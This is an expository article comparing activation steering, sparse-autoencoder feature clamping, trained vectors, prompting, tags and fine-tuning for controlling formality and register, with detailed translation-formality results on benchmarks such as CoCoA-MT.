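# Activation steering compared with prompting, fine-tuning and tags for controlling style and register

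## Style, register and the methods for controlling them

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. The method became popular in 2023, and most early work used it to control topic, sentiment and honesty. Style is a natural next target because people who build translators, customer-service bots and writing tools want some control over how formal, polite or slangy the output is.

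Developers can already control style and register more easily than with steering by writing an instruction, showing the model a few examples, attaching a marker such as "formal" to the input, or training the model further. Steering has to outperform these methods or add something to them, and it has struggled to do so on general benchmarks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two models. No steering method expressed its target more strongly than a written prompt without doing more damage elsewhere. The targets were general concepts from a long list, though, so the results may not apply to register.

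### Style and register

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation and a relationship. "I would be grateful if you could send the figures by Friday" and "can you get me those numbers by fri?" make the same request in different registers. Style is broader. It includes register as well as habits that have little to do with the situation, such as sarcasm, a taste for long sentences, or one translator's way of handling dialogue.

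Linguists have not agreed on how many registers there are. Martin Joos counted five levels in spoken English, from "frozen" language such as an oath, whose wording never changes, to the private talk of a family. Other linguists divide registers differently, and formality changes gradually from one level to the next. If a method offers only "formal" and "informal", users cannot request a level in between.

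Someone asking "Are you tired?" in German must choose between *Sind Sie müde?*, for a stranger or a customer, and *Bist du müde?*, for a friend or a child. The pronoun and the verb both change. English "you" doesn't show which is meant, so a human or machine translator has to get that information from somewhere else.

Formality is easier to measure in German than in English, because a program can count *Sie* and *du*, but no program can settle how casual an English email is. Matched accuracy, the usual score in translation work, relies on such markers. It is the share of translations with the requested kind of marker, among those that contain an annotated marker of formality. Suppose researchers request *Sie* for 100 English sentences, and 60 of the translations contain a marker, which is formal in 54 of them. Matched accuracy excludes the 40 translations without a marker, so it is 54/60,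 or 90%, although only 54 of the 100 translations are visibly formal.

The right register also depends on the language and the setting, which a two-valued label doesn't capture. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested the open model Gemma-3-27B with free-text instructions instead of labels. For online forums, the model followed each language's conventions. Hindi and Japanese build deference to strangers into the grammar, whereas German, Spanish and Italian speakers address strangers online informally. No single label is correct for forums in all five languages, so a benchmark that requires one will count some sensible translations as errors.

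### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by predicting one token, appending it, and predicting again. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, and engineers call this running total the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards, an activation has 1,600 entries.

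Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" cannot reflect whether the word means a pub or a rod, because the words that settle this come later. Likewise, an edit to an activation can affect later tokens but not earlier ones.

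Anyone who wants to control the output can therefore change the text that goes in, the weights, or the activations.

### Prompts, examples, tags and fine-tuning

Prompting means telling the model what to do, with an instruction such as "Answer in a formal tone." Chat models are already trained to follow instructions, so this method takes much less work than the others. The instruction often sits in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's messages. Since results depend on who writes the instruction, benchmark designers have begun using language models to write it. In *AxBench*, a large benchmark of control methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave a model the name of each target concept and had it write the prompt.

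Few-shot prompting puts examples of the desired output in the prompt. This is useful for register because five casual messages convey a tone that is hard to describe. The model has to process those examples again with every request.

A tag is a marker in the input whose meaning the model learns in training. *Sockeye 3* (2022), a paper on a translation toolkit, describes a tag for formality. It reports further training of a general translation model on contrasting formal and informal translations, such as *Sind Sie müde?* and *Bist du müde?*, with a special prefix on the source sentence to mark the level. The training data also included an equal amount of ordinary translation data without labels, presumably to preserve the model's general skill. After training, the prefix alone sets the register. Tags of this kind work well in translation, but developers must choose the levels before training,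 and a tag has no particular meaning to a model that never trained on it.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the wanted output. An algorithm nudges the weights, over and over, so that the examples become more probable. Full fine-tuning moves all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes them and trains a small addition. Where a layer used to multiply by a matrix W, it now multiplies by

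W + BA

with B tall and narrow and A short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A eight rows, the two together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Either way the developer ends up with a model that has one style built in, and a second style takes a second round of training.

### How activation steering works

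The commonest recipe is difference in means. For formality it starts with two sets of texts, one formal and one casual, that ideally match in everything else. The model reads them all while a program records the activations at one chosen layer. The program averages the activations over each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on formal texts) − (mean activation on casual texts)

This v is the steering vector. Later, while the model writes, the program adds a multiple of v to the activation h at the same layer, token after token:

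h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes towards casual writing. The remaining layers process h′ as they would have processed h.

Activations with three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the formal texts average (2, 1, 0) and the casual texts (0, 1, 1). Then v = (2, 0, −1). If the model is midway through a sentence with h = (1, 1, 1), and α is 0.5, the new activation is

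(1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (2, 1, 0.5).

The middle entry does not change because the formal and casual averages are equal there. With α = −0.5 the result is (0, 1, 1.5). With α = 10 it is (21, 1, −9), which is far from both averages, and in a real model a change that large tends to ruin the text.

The subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets. If the formal texts are contracts and the casual ones are party invitations, v will represent the topics of law and parties as well as register. Benchmarks can have the same problem. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contain the concept, while the model under study wrote the examples without it, in response to other instructions. The difference can then include differences between the two models' writing styles, which would be a serious flaw in research on style. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having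 a single model write both responses to the same instruction.

Researchers choose the layer and strength of steering by trial. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings at one layer after another. The effect was present at the first layer, grew until the sixth, and then weakened. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without steering. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran similar tests on seven behaviours. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the chat model with 7 billion parameters, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the one with 13 billion. Panickssery and colleagues also limited the strength, because larger multiples of the vector reduced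 the quality of the writing, as rated by both human readers and GPT-4.

Steering strengths from different papers can't be compared directly without knowing how each paper scaled the vector and set α. Wu and colleagues first scale v to length 1, then set α as a multiple of the largest reading they had observed for that concept. In the toy example, v has length √5, about 2.24, so a shift that took α = 0.5 with the raw vector takes α ≈ 1.12 with the scaled one.

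### Sparse autoencoders and feature clamping

Difference in means requires researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from ordinary, unlabeled text, and researchers then search the dictionary for a direction they can use.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

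x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is the decoder direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training pulls x̂ towards x and penalises non-zero feature values. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

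Feature clamping fixes one feature f at a chosen value c while the model generates. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, Templeton and colleagues set aside the error, x − x̂, and put it back at the end, so that the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture survives the edit. The encoder reads the feature's current value z_f, the program overwrites it with c, and the decoder rebuilds the activation. Only one term of the sum has changed, from z_f d_f to c d_f, so the new reconstruction is x̂ + (c − z_f) d_f. With the error restored, the activation becomes

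x′ = x̂ + (c − z_f) d_f + (x − x̂) = x + (c − z_f) d_f.

Because the reconstruction cancels out, clamping a feature is activation steering along its decoder direction, with a strength at each token equal to the feature's chosen value minus its current value.

The toy numbers show how clamping differs from plain addition. Let d_f be (2, 0, −1) and c be 0.7. On a token where the feature is at 0.2, clamping adds 0.5 × (2, 0, −1), the same shift as before. If the feature is already at 0.7, nothing changes, and at 0.9 the activation moves slightly back. Addition would have shifted all of these tokens by the same amount. When the feature is at zero, the two methods coincide, because clamping adds c times the direction. AxBench used plain addition for its SAE features, and Jørgensen and Hansen went back to clamping. For a formality feature, the choice should matter most in text that is already fairly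 formal, where addition still pushes the activation further in the formal direction.

Researchers usually clamp features far outside their natural range. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the highest value a feature had reached on their data. At around 100 times that value, the model tended to repeat one token endlessly. They suspect that values outside the natural range are necessary because clamping changes only one feature, while several related features rise together in ordinary text.

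The harder problem is finding the right feature. The features in an SAE's dictionary have no names, and according to Wu and colleagues, the names that language models give them tend to describe single words and miss more abstract traits. Formality is one such trait. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to improve the naming by matching features to the tags people had put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and the features they chose this way steered much better than the ones in AxBench. A poor result for an SAE can therefore mean that someone clamped the wrong feature.

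### Trained vectors

The difference-in-means method finds a direction v that separates formal from informal texts in the model's activations as it reads them. The method relies on v also making the model write formally when added during generation, but includes no step to test this. Trained vectors are optimized directly for their effect on what the model writes.

The supervised steering vector in AxBench starts as an unknown vector w, which the program adds to every activation at one layer. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model itself, then adjusts w so that the example responses become as probable as possible:

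choose w to maximise Σ log P(next token of the example | prompt and earlier tokens, with h + w in place of h)

This is the same objective as in fine-tuning, but the weights are frozen and only w is trained. In GPT-2-XL, that would mean training 1,600 numbers instead of 1.5 billion.

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, uses one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. Wu and colleagues introduced it in the same benchmark. For detection, the program takes the dot product of each activation with w and sets negative results to zero, which gives a reading of how strongly the concept is present at that token. For production, it adds w to every activation, multiplied during training by the average of the k highest readings in the sequence:

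h′ = h + (average of the k highest readings) × w

The training objective combines the probability of the example responses with a penalty on all detector readings outside the top k, to keep the readings low where the concept is absent. After training, the user picks a strength α, and the formula is again h + αw.

Trained vectors fall between steering and fine-tuning. Like fine-tuning, they need labelled examples and gradient descent, but they produce a single vector that the user can scale or switch off. A report that "steering works" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters used. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 came fairly close to LoRA, difference in means trailed far behind, and the supervised steering vector did worst, so training alone does not guarantee good results. Researchers have kept adding methods to this family. Yang and colleagues include vectors with a learned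 gate that sets the strength token by token, and hypernetworks, which are separate networks that produce a steering vector from a written description of the target.

### Origins and early claims

Vector arithmetic of this kind is older than chatbots. Image-generation researchers had added a "smile" direction to faces, and researchers studying word vectors had solved analogies by adding and subtracting them. In 2020 the Plug and Play Language Model used a classifier to shift activations towards an attribute, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find steering vectors for individual sentences.

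Turner and colleagues compute a steering vector without optimisation. Their method, activation addition, takes two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second prompt's activations at a chosen layer from the first's. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations at a chosen position in the user's prompt. Without steering, their model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

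A steering vector made from a single contrasting pair is noisy, so in contrastive activation addition Panickssery and colleagues averaged over many pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They averaged the differences in activations at that letter and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, which is a model's readiness to accept changes to itself. Register appeared only in the content of a corrigibility question, which asked the model to consent to speaking "in more slang and less formal language".

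Feature clamping became widely known in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the same effect. Other features are closer to style, such as one that responds to sarcasm and one that seems to represent the assistant's role in a dialogue. With the assistant feature clamped at minus two times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person. Templeton and colleagues ran these experiments to test whether the features do what their labels suggest, and they left a rigorous comparison with other steering methods to future work. In an informal check of seven features, they found that vectors made from one or two examples worked about as well as clamping for two features and failed for the other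 five. They warned that with more examples the simpler vectors might do as well as clamping or better. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) cites demonstrations such as the bridge as the source of its starting hypothesis that feature steering might be a promising way to change a model's output.

Researchers in these years claimed several advantages for steering over prompting, of which control over degree has proved the most durable. A user can ask for "slightly more formal" in a prompt but can't specify exactly how much more, whereas steering strength is set by a number, α. Panickssery and colleagues added that a vector pools many examples and so isolates the behaviour better than one written instruction can. They also found that the two methods can have a larger effect together than either has alone. On held-out questions about corrigibility, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the answer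 matching the behaviour an average probability of 0.57 without intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. For refusal, however, the system prompt alone reached 0.95, above both the vector (0.86) and the combination (0.92).

Turner and colleagues argued that steering might produce combinations of style and content that prompting might not. A model that imitates eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the abilities needed to write eloquent mathematics, but there may be no prompt that brings them out together, because nothing in the training text combined them. Steering that could do so would be useful for controlling style, since writers ask for such mixtures of register and content. However, the argument was a thought experiment about a model that only reproduces the distribution of its training text, and a chat model trained to follow instructions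 doesn't fit that description.

The other selling point of activation steering was how little compute it can require. Activation addition needs two prompts and no training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot of compute to train, but it is trained only once and yields millions of directions, including some that nobody thought to look for.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Activation steering can easily look better than prompting when the prompting baseline is weak. Turner and colleagues compared toxicity scores on OPT, an open model from 2022. The score was 0.134 without intervention, 0.112 with their steering vector, and 0.200 with a prompting baseline, whose figure they took from earlier work. This is a poor test of prompting, because the prompt made the text more toxic than no prompt did and OPT was not a chat model. They left out fine-tuning because they wanted to consider only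 lighter methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen raise the opposite complaint, that a prompt can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the question is what SAEs have learned, but it has little force for someone who only needs formal German. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the prompt result matters for most practical purposes. A fair test therefore needs a competently written prompt and a model that can follow it. Yang and colleagues include both a fixed one-line instruction and a prompt that a language model writes for each concept, which shows how much the result depends on the wording.

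A fair comparison also requires all methods to aim at the same target. Most of the evidence above concerns topics rather than registers. The prompts that Jørgensen and Hansen take from AxBench tell the model to incorporate a concept into its response, and a model can do this for slang by discussing it in academic prose, without using any. Even methods that aim at formality can have different targets, as with a tag that stands for *Sie* and a vector derived from business emails.

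The methods compared should also get the same examples. AxBench gives its trained methods 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Fine-tuning uses only the half with the concept, and the prompt writer sees only the concept's name. The informal test by Templeton and colleagues compared a vector made from a handful of sentences with a dictionary that took a great deal of computing to learn. Few-shot prompting is the natural comparison for a steering vector because both can start from the same small set of texts.

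Differences in tuning effort are easier to overlook. For each concept, AxBench tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, picked the best strength on one half and tested it on the other. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for every feature, with repeated cross-validation. The prompt had no strength setting to adjust, so it got one attempt per instruction. Splitting the instructions prevents the crudest kind of overfitting, but the steering methods were still tuned when the prompt was not. A fairer design would also try 14 wordings of the prompt. Prompting won in AxBench despite this disadvantage, which makes its lead more convincing.

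Text quality has to be equal, or else the steering strength decides the contest by itself. Turning up α buys more of the target at the price of fluency and relevance. AxBench handles this with a single score. A language model as judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

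The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 2, and ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. A response that is relevant and full of the concept but unreadable, rated 2, 2 and 0, scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A single number still doesn't show the trade-off between effect and side effects, and Yang and colleagues prefer to plot the whole curve of one against the other as the strength rises. For register, such a curve is useful for comparing how formal each method gets at the same level of fluency and faithfulness to the content.

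Finally, no method should be tuned to the measure used to evaluate it. In AxBench, the same judge helps choose the steering strength and gives the final scores, so its biases affect both, even though the instructions differ. In the experiments of Jørgensen and Hansen, GPT-4o-mini writes the prompts and GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, grades the outputs, which might favour prompting. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from two-option questions and tested them largely on more two-option questions, though they also had GPT-4 judge free-form answers.

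Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, showed that multiple-choice tests of steering can be badly misleading, using an example about register. They applied the corrigibility vector and asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model picked yes when given two options, but without the options it answered that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". They recommend testing on open-ended text, comparing the results with the unsteered model, and using scores that can be compared across behaviours.

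They also want evaluators to look at probabilities, because one sampled answer doesn't show whether another was almost as likely. In another of their cases, a vector for short-sighted choices seemed to have failed because the model chose to wait a year for a better car. But at the decisive word, "latter" (waiting) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random seed could have produced the short-sighted choice. A test of formality that samples one reply per prompt has the same problem whenever a steering vector leaves *du* and *Sie* about equally likely.

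## Translation experiments on formality with tags, fine-tuning, prompts and trained vectors

Translation from English into German or Japanese is a good test of register control, because the system has to choose a register that the English doesn't specify, and a program can count its choices. The formal and informal translations should also have the same content, so the test can show whether a method distorts the meaning when it changes the formality.

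Without formality control, translation systems often favor one level of formality, so users who want the other need a way to request it. In *CoCoA-MT*, Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) ran 300 English sentences through two commercial systems and had professional translators label the output. In Hindi, 82% of one system's translations and 88% of the other's were formal. In Italian, 75% and 93% were informal. German was split roughly evenly. In Japanese, 29% of one system's translations and 74% of the other's were formal, and at least a fifth of each system's translations mixed levels or lacked a necessary marker.

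### Politeness tags

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, added politeness tags to English sentences and trained an English–German translator on the result. The training data, 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, had no politeness labels, so they wrote rules to label it. A parser identified the pronouns and verbs in each German sentence. The rules labelled a sentence informal if it contained a form of *du* or an imperative such as *Ruf mich zurück* ("Call me back"), and polite if it contained a form of *Sie*. At the start of a sentence, *Sie* can also mean "they", so there the rules checked that the English contained "you" or "your". They labelled about 0.48 million sentences polite, 1.09 million informal and the remaining 4 million neutral.

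During training, only half of the labelled sentences had their tag, with a new selection on each pass, so that the translation model would still work without one. Half of the neutral sentences had a random tag, which trained the model to ignore the tag when a sentence addresses nobody. Otherwise it might have learned to insert *Sie* whenever the tag was polite.

The tags worked very well in Sennrich and colleagues' test on 2,000 subtitles containing "you". Without a tag, 1,471 translations were informal and 351 polite. With the polite tag, 1,728 were polite and 64 informal, and with the informal tag, 1,831 were informal and 28 polite. Among translations marked as polite or informal, 96% followed the polite tag and 98% the informal one. On 2,000 random subtitles, most of which address nobody, the number of neutral translations barely changed (1,385 without a tag, 1,386 with the polite tag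 and 1,365 with the informal one). Strong cues in the English overrode the tag, so "You foolish boy" remained *Du dummer Junge* even with the polite tag.

The same rules labelled the training data and scored the output, so the experiment could not reveal a mistake in the rules. A second measure, BLEU, does not depend on them and scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation. BLEU rose from 20.7 without tags to 23.9 when each tag matched the register of the human translation. It fell to 17.9 when every sentence had the polite tag, because the human translations were more often informal. BLEU therefore penalises a change of register, and a drop in BLEU after a register request doesn't necessarily mean that the translation got worse.

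English has no pronoun to count, so tags for formal and informal English need another source of labels. Niu, Rao and Carpuat (2018), in *Multi-Task Neural Models for Translating Between Styles Within and Across Languages*, worked on translation from French. They started from 110,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, each with a formal rewrite by a crowd worker, and used one language model for each register. For every English subtitle s they computed

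CED(s) = H_formal(s) − H_informal(s)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives the words a low probability. The sentences with the lowest scores became the formal training examples, and Niu and colleagues picked the informal ones the same way in reverse. Because the formal sentences are rewrites of the informal ones, their topics match and should largely cancel in the subtraction. Matched texts do the same job in a difference-in-means vector.

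Niu and colleagues then trained one network both to translate from French and to rewrite English sentences in the other register. In one version, only the rewriting examples had tags, but the network could still translate French into the requested register, so the meaning of the tags had carried over from rewriting to translation. To check this, they asked crowd workers to compare the formal and informal translations of the same French sentence and rate how much they differed in formality.

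### CoCoA-MT and matched accuracy

Nădejde and colleagues built CoCoA-MT, a dataset that made formality experiments comparable across languages. The English sentences come from written chats about topics such as sport and fashion, from telephone conversations and from simulated customer-support calls. Almost all contain "you". Professional translators wrote a formal translation of each sentence, then made it informal with as few changes as possible. They also marked the phrases that show how formal each translation is. Each language has 400 training sentences (1,000 for Japanese) and 600 test sentences.

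The languages differ greatly in how they express formality. In the formal training translations, the translators labelled 34 different words as showing formality in Hindi and 619 in Japanese, though the Japanese set had more sentences. Most of the Hindi words were pronouns, and most of the Japanese words were verbs.

A program computes matched accuracy by looking for the marked phrases in a system's output. A translation counts as formal if it contains at least one phrase from the formal version and none from the informal version, and the other way round for informal. If a system asked for formal German produces 60 formal translations, 10 informal ones and 30 that fit neither description, it scores 60/70, or 86%, because the calculation leaves out the 30.

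Those 30 may include translations that avoid addressing anyone, translations that mix *Sie* and *du*, and good formal translations whose wording differs from the marked phrases. A system that produced 6 formal translations, 1 informal one and 93 that avoid addressing anyone would also score 86%.

Nădejde and colleagues compared the program's labels with the translators' labels for the two commercial systems' output. The program's formal and informal labels were correct 90% of the time on average, but it found only 64% of the translations that the translators had labelled formal or informal. German had the best results, at 97% and 77%. In Japanese, the program's labels were correct only 70% of the time and it missed about half of the cases, so the Japanese scores are less reliable.

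*Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (Jauregi Unanue, Sadoughi and colleagues, 2026) added a strict version that divides by all the translations, so the example would score 60/100, or 60%. It doesn't reward evasion, but it counts good formal translations as failures when they use other words. The two scores are most useful together.

### Fine-tuning on contrastive pairs

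Nădejde and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary translation models on the 400 to 1,000 tagged sentences for each language. They repeated these sentences five times and mixed them with an equal amount of unlabelled text. The training examples came from the chats and telephone conversations, so the customer-support calls tested whether the tags worked in a new setting. The table gives matched accuracy in per cent.

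| Target language | Chat and telephone, formal | Chat and telephone, informal | Customer support, formal | Customer support, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.2 | 82.2 | 97.8 | 45.0 |
| Spanish | 61.8 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 47.8 |
| French | 76.4 | 61.9 | 98.3 | 13.4 |
| Italian | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Hindi | 93.7 | 70.1 | 96.3 | 36.7 |
| Japanese | 84.8 | 84.4 | 68.8 | 83.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 91.4 | 53.8 |

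A few hundred examples were enough to give good control in familiar settings, but in customer support the models often kept their earlier level of formality. Before fine-tuning, the French model used formal address in every scorable support sentence, and afterwards it complied with only 13% of requests for informal address. The high formal scores in the customer support column are weak evidence of the tag's effect, because the German, French and Hindi models were already formal there at least 82% of the time.

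General translation quality fell little, if at all. German lost at most 0.7 BLEU points on two ordinary test sets, and no other language lost more than 0.1. French gained 2.4 points on transcribed talks, which Nădejde and colleagues attribute to training on spoken language.

*Sockeye 3* describes a replication of this experiment in four languages. Its accuracies match the customer-support columns above to the decimal, so they are probably the same result rather than independent confirmation. The paper describes the accuracy as high, but it is high only for formal requests in German, Spanish and Hindi and for informal requests in Japanese.

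Human ratings were similar. The models had to translate Reddit comments informally and customer-service dialogues formally, and translators judged the results. In German, 80% of the informal and 90% of the formal translations matched the requested formality, up from about 50% and 57% without control. The match rate for formal Italian rose from under 1% to 93%, but the rate for informal French reached only 38%, and the rate for formal Japanese fell from 82% to 69%. Ratings of translation quality stayed level or rose slightly.

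The quality of the labels mattered more than their number. Nădejde and colleagues repeated the training with sentences labelled by rules like those of Sennrich and colleagues. German accuracy, averaged over both registers, was 58% with these labels and 80% with the hand-made pairs. Increasing the number of distinct rule-labelled sentences from 800 to 4,000 did not help. Sennrich and colleagues had succeeded with the same kind of rules, but they used 1.57 million labelled sentences and included the tag from the start of training.

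Some of the changes went beyond grammar. For "Thanks so much for asking", the German model wrote *Danke so viel* in the informal version and the more polished *Vielen Dank* in the formal one. The training pairs rarely showed such changes, so the model had apparently linked the tag to a wider idea of formality from its earlier training, though the evidence is a handful of examples.

### Vectors trained with the translator

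The closest early contest between vectors and tags took place inside translation models with two halves. The encoder turns the source sentence into one vector per token, and the decoder consults those vectors as it writes. A tag goes through the encoder as one more token. In 2021, Schioppa, Sokolov and colleagues, in *Controlling Machine Translation for Multiple Attributes with Additive Interventions*, left the text alone and added a vector to the encoder's output instead:

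z̃ₜ = zₜ + Σₐ wₐVₐ

Here zₜ is the encoder's vector for token t, Vₐ is the vector for an attribute a, such as politeness or length, and wₐ sets its strength. Every token gets the same addition. Training switched each attribute off at random for 20% of the examples, so the model could also translate without any requested attributes.

The additive intervention of Schioppa and colleagues uses the same formula as activation steering, h′ = h + αv, but they trained the vector together with the translator's weights, on German sentences labelled with the rules of Sennrich and colleagues. The decoder had a full training run to learn what the vector means, as it would with a tag. A steering vector is added to a frozen model, so it has to match a direction the model already uses, whether the target is politeness or a literary translator's style. An additive intervention is therefore closer to a tag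 that enters halfway through the network than to a steering vector.

The strength w also has a different meaning, because its values label categories. Schioppa and colleagues set it to 0.5 for German sentences without a politeness marker, 1.0 for polite ones and 1.5 for informal ones, and trained V to fit those values. Their order is arbitrary, so the scale doesn't run from casual to polite, and 1.25 has no defined meaning. At 0.5 the model often avoided addressing the listener directly. For example, it translated "What would you like to eat?" as *Was will man essen?*, which means "What would one like to eat?"

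Tags controlled politeness in German subtitles better than trained vectors did. Without control, the translator produced the requested register for 63% of polite requests and 8.5% of informal ones. Eight variants of tagging raised these figures to 84–88% and 78–83%, and the vectors raised them to 78% and 70–71%. For Japanese politeness, where Schioppa and colleagues reported only BLEU, the two methods were about even. Their overall claim that vectors give better control than tagging rests mainly on length, where the vector could set any ratio of translation length to source length but the tags offered only five classes.

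Raising the vector's informal strength from 1.5 to 1.9 after training brought accuracy to about 80%, matching the tags. Higher settings raised accuracy above 85% but lowered BLEU somewhat. Being able to adjust strength after training is an advantage over tags, but it also gave the vector an extra round of tuning that the tags did not get. The same imbalance complicates comparisons of steering with prompting.

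Schioppa and colleagues came closest to steering when they added control to an already trained translation model. They froze about 86% of its weights and trained the vectors together with the last two decoder layers, which took a fifth of the original training time. Requesting the correct politeness and length then raised BLEU on informal subtitles from 13.0 to 18.0, compared with a rise from 12.8 to 19.3 for a similar model trained with vectors from the start. Adding control later therefore gave most of the benefit with much less training time, but it still required changing some of the model's weights.

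Rippeth and Post (2022), in *Additive Interventions Yield Robust Multi-Domain Machine Translation Models*, repeated the comparison of vectors and tags on a much larger scale, with 229 million general English–French sentence pairs and smaller labelled collections. Their labels named subject areas, such as banking, law and recorded talks, rather than registers. With the right label, differences between the two methods were mostly insignificant. In the models trained on all the data, vectors scored 51.9 BLEU on banking and 59.9 on law, compared with 52.0 and 59.8 for tags, though tags scored higher on talks, at 43.7 to 41.3.

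The tag and vector models behaved differently when the label was wrong or missing. A wrong vector changed translations little, but a wrong tag could ruin them, sometimes by filling them with stray text from the collection the tag named, such as HTML codes from software manuals. On general news without a label, the vector model scored 41.6 and the tag model 36.8.

Rippeth and Post call this robustness, a fair description when a program has to guess the subject area and may guess badly. It is less attractive for register, because someone who asks for *du* in a business letter wants *du*, however odd the request looks. If translations stay much the same whatever the label, the label has little control over them. A model trained on the same data with no labels scored 52.1 on banking and 59.8 on law, so the labels can't have had much effect there. The lower politeness accuracy of Schioppa and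 colleagues' vectors is consistent with weak control, but Rippeth and Post did not test formality.

In *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models*, Rippeth, Agrawal and Carpuat (2022) fine-tuned two large multilingual models, mBART and mT5, each on CoCoA-MT pairs in four languages at once, with a learned vector for each of the formal, informal and neutral registers. In German, mBART's accuracy rose from 69% to 96% for formal requests and from 31% to 77% for informal ones. The fine-tuned mT5 reached at least 98% in every language and register. Separate German models, one fine-tuned for each register, scored 100% and 98.5%.

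These figures come from about 100 held-out sentences per language, which Rippeth and colleagues consider too few for firm conclusions. After further training, mT5's BLEU for formal German rose to 86.8, compared with 49.1 for the specialised model, and a score that high is hard to believe. Rippeth and colleagues also did not test tags on the same models, so the experiment shows that trained vectors can control formality but not whether they do so better than tags.

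They also compared training on sentences that each appeared in both registers with training on twice as many sentences that each appeared in only one. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the more varied set improved translation quality by 3.2 BLEU points for formal and 5.4 for informal. Training on pairs kept the model's formal and informal outputs closer, which is useful when only the register should change.

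### Prompted models

Large language models made it possible to control register without training. IWSLT's *Formality track*, a shared task at a conference on spoken-language translation, gave participants two baselines. One was a translation model fine-tuned following the approach of Nădejde and colleagues. The other was XGLM, a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, prompted with 16 examples.

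RAMP, a 2023 method by Sarti and colleagues, refined few-shot prompting by retrieving labelled translations relevant to the new sentence, adding them to the prompt and marking the phrases that expressed the attribute. With BLOOM, a 175-billion-parameter model, it reached 97.3% matched accuracy on CoCoA-MT, about as good as fine-tuning. With the smaller XGLM, it reached 93.8%.

Jauregi Unanue and colleagues compared several methods. They fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 600 million parameters, using a tag, fine-tuned Qwen3 8B with LoRA, and prompted Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. The table gives averages over eight languages. The estimated quality scores, from 0 to 100, come from a separate model that rates a translation without seeing a human version.

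| System and method | Matched accuracy (%) | Strict accuracy (%) | BLEU | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, no control | 50.0 | 28.0 | 23.3 | 52.9 |
| NLLB, tag and fine-tuning | 96.6 | 68.7 | 40.7 | 68.3 |
| NLLB, with preference training added | 99.2 | 70.3 | 39.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, LoRA | 96.4 | 67.0 | 37.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, instruction only | 84.3 | 56.4 | 34.3 | 81.8 |
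| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2 examples | 96.3 | 64.8 | 37.0 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 16 examples | 98.7 | 70.3 | 41.2 | 81.6 |

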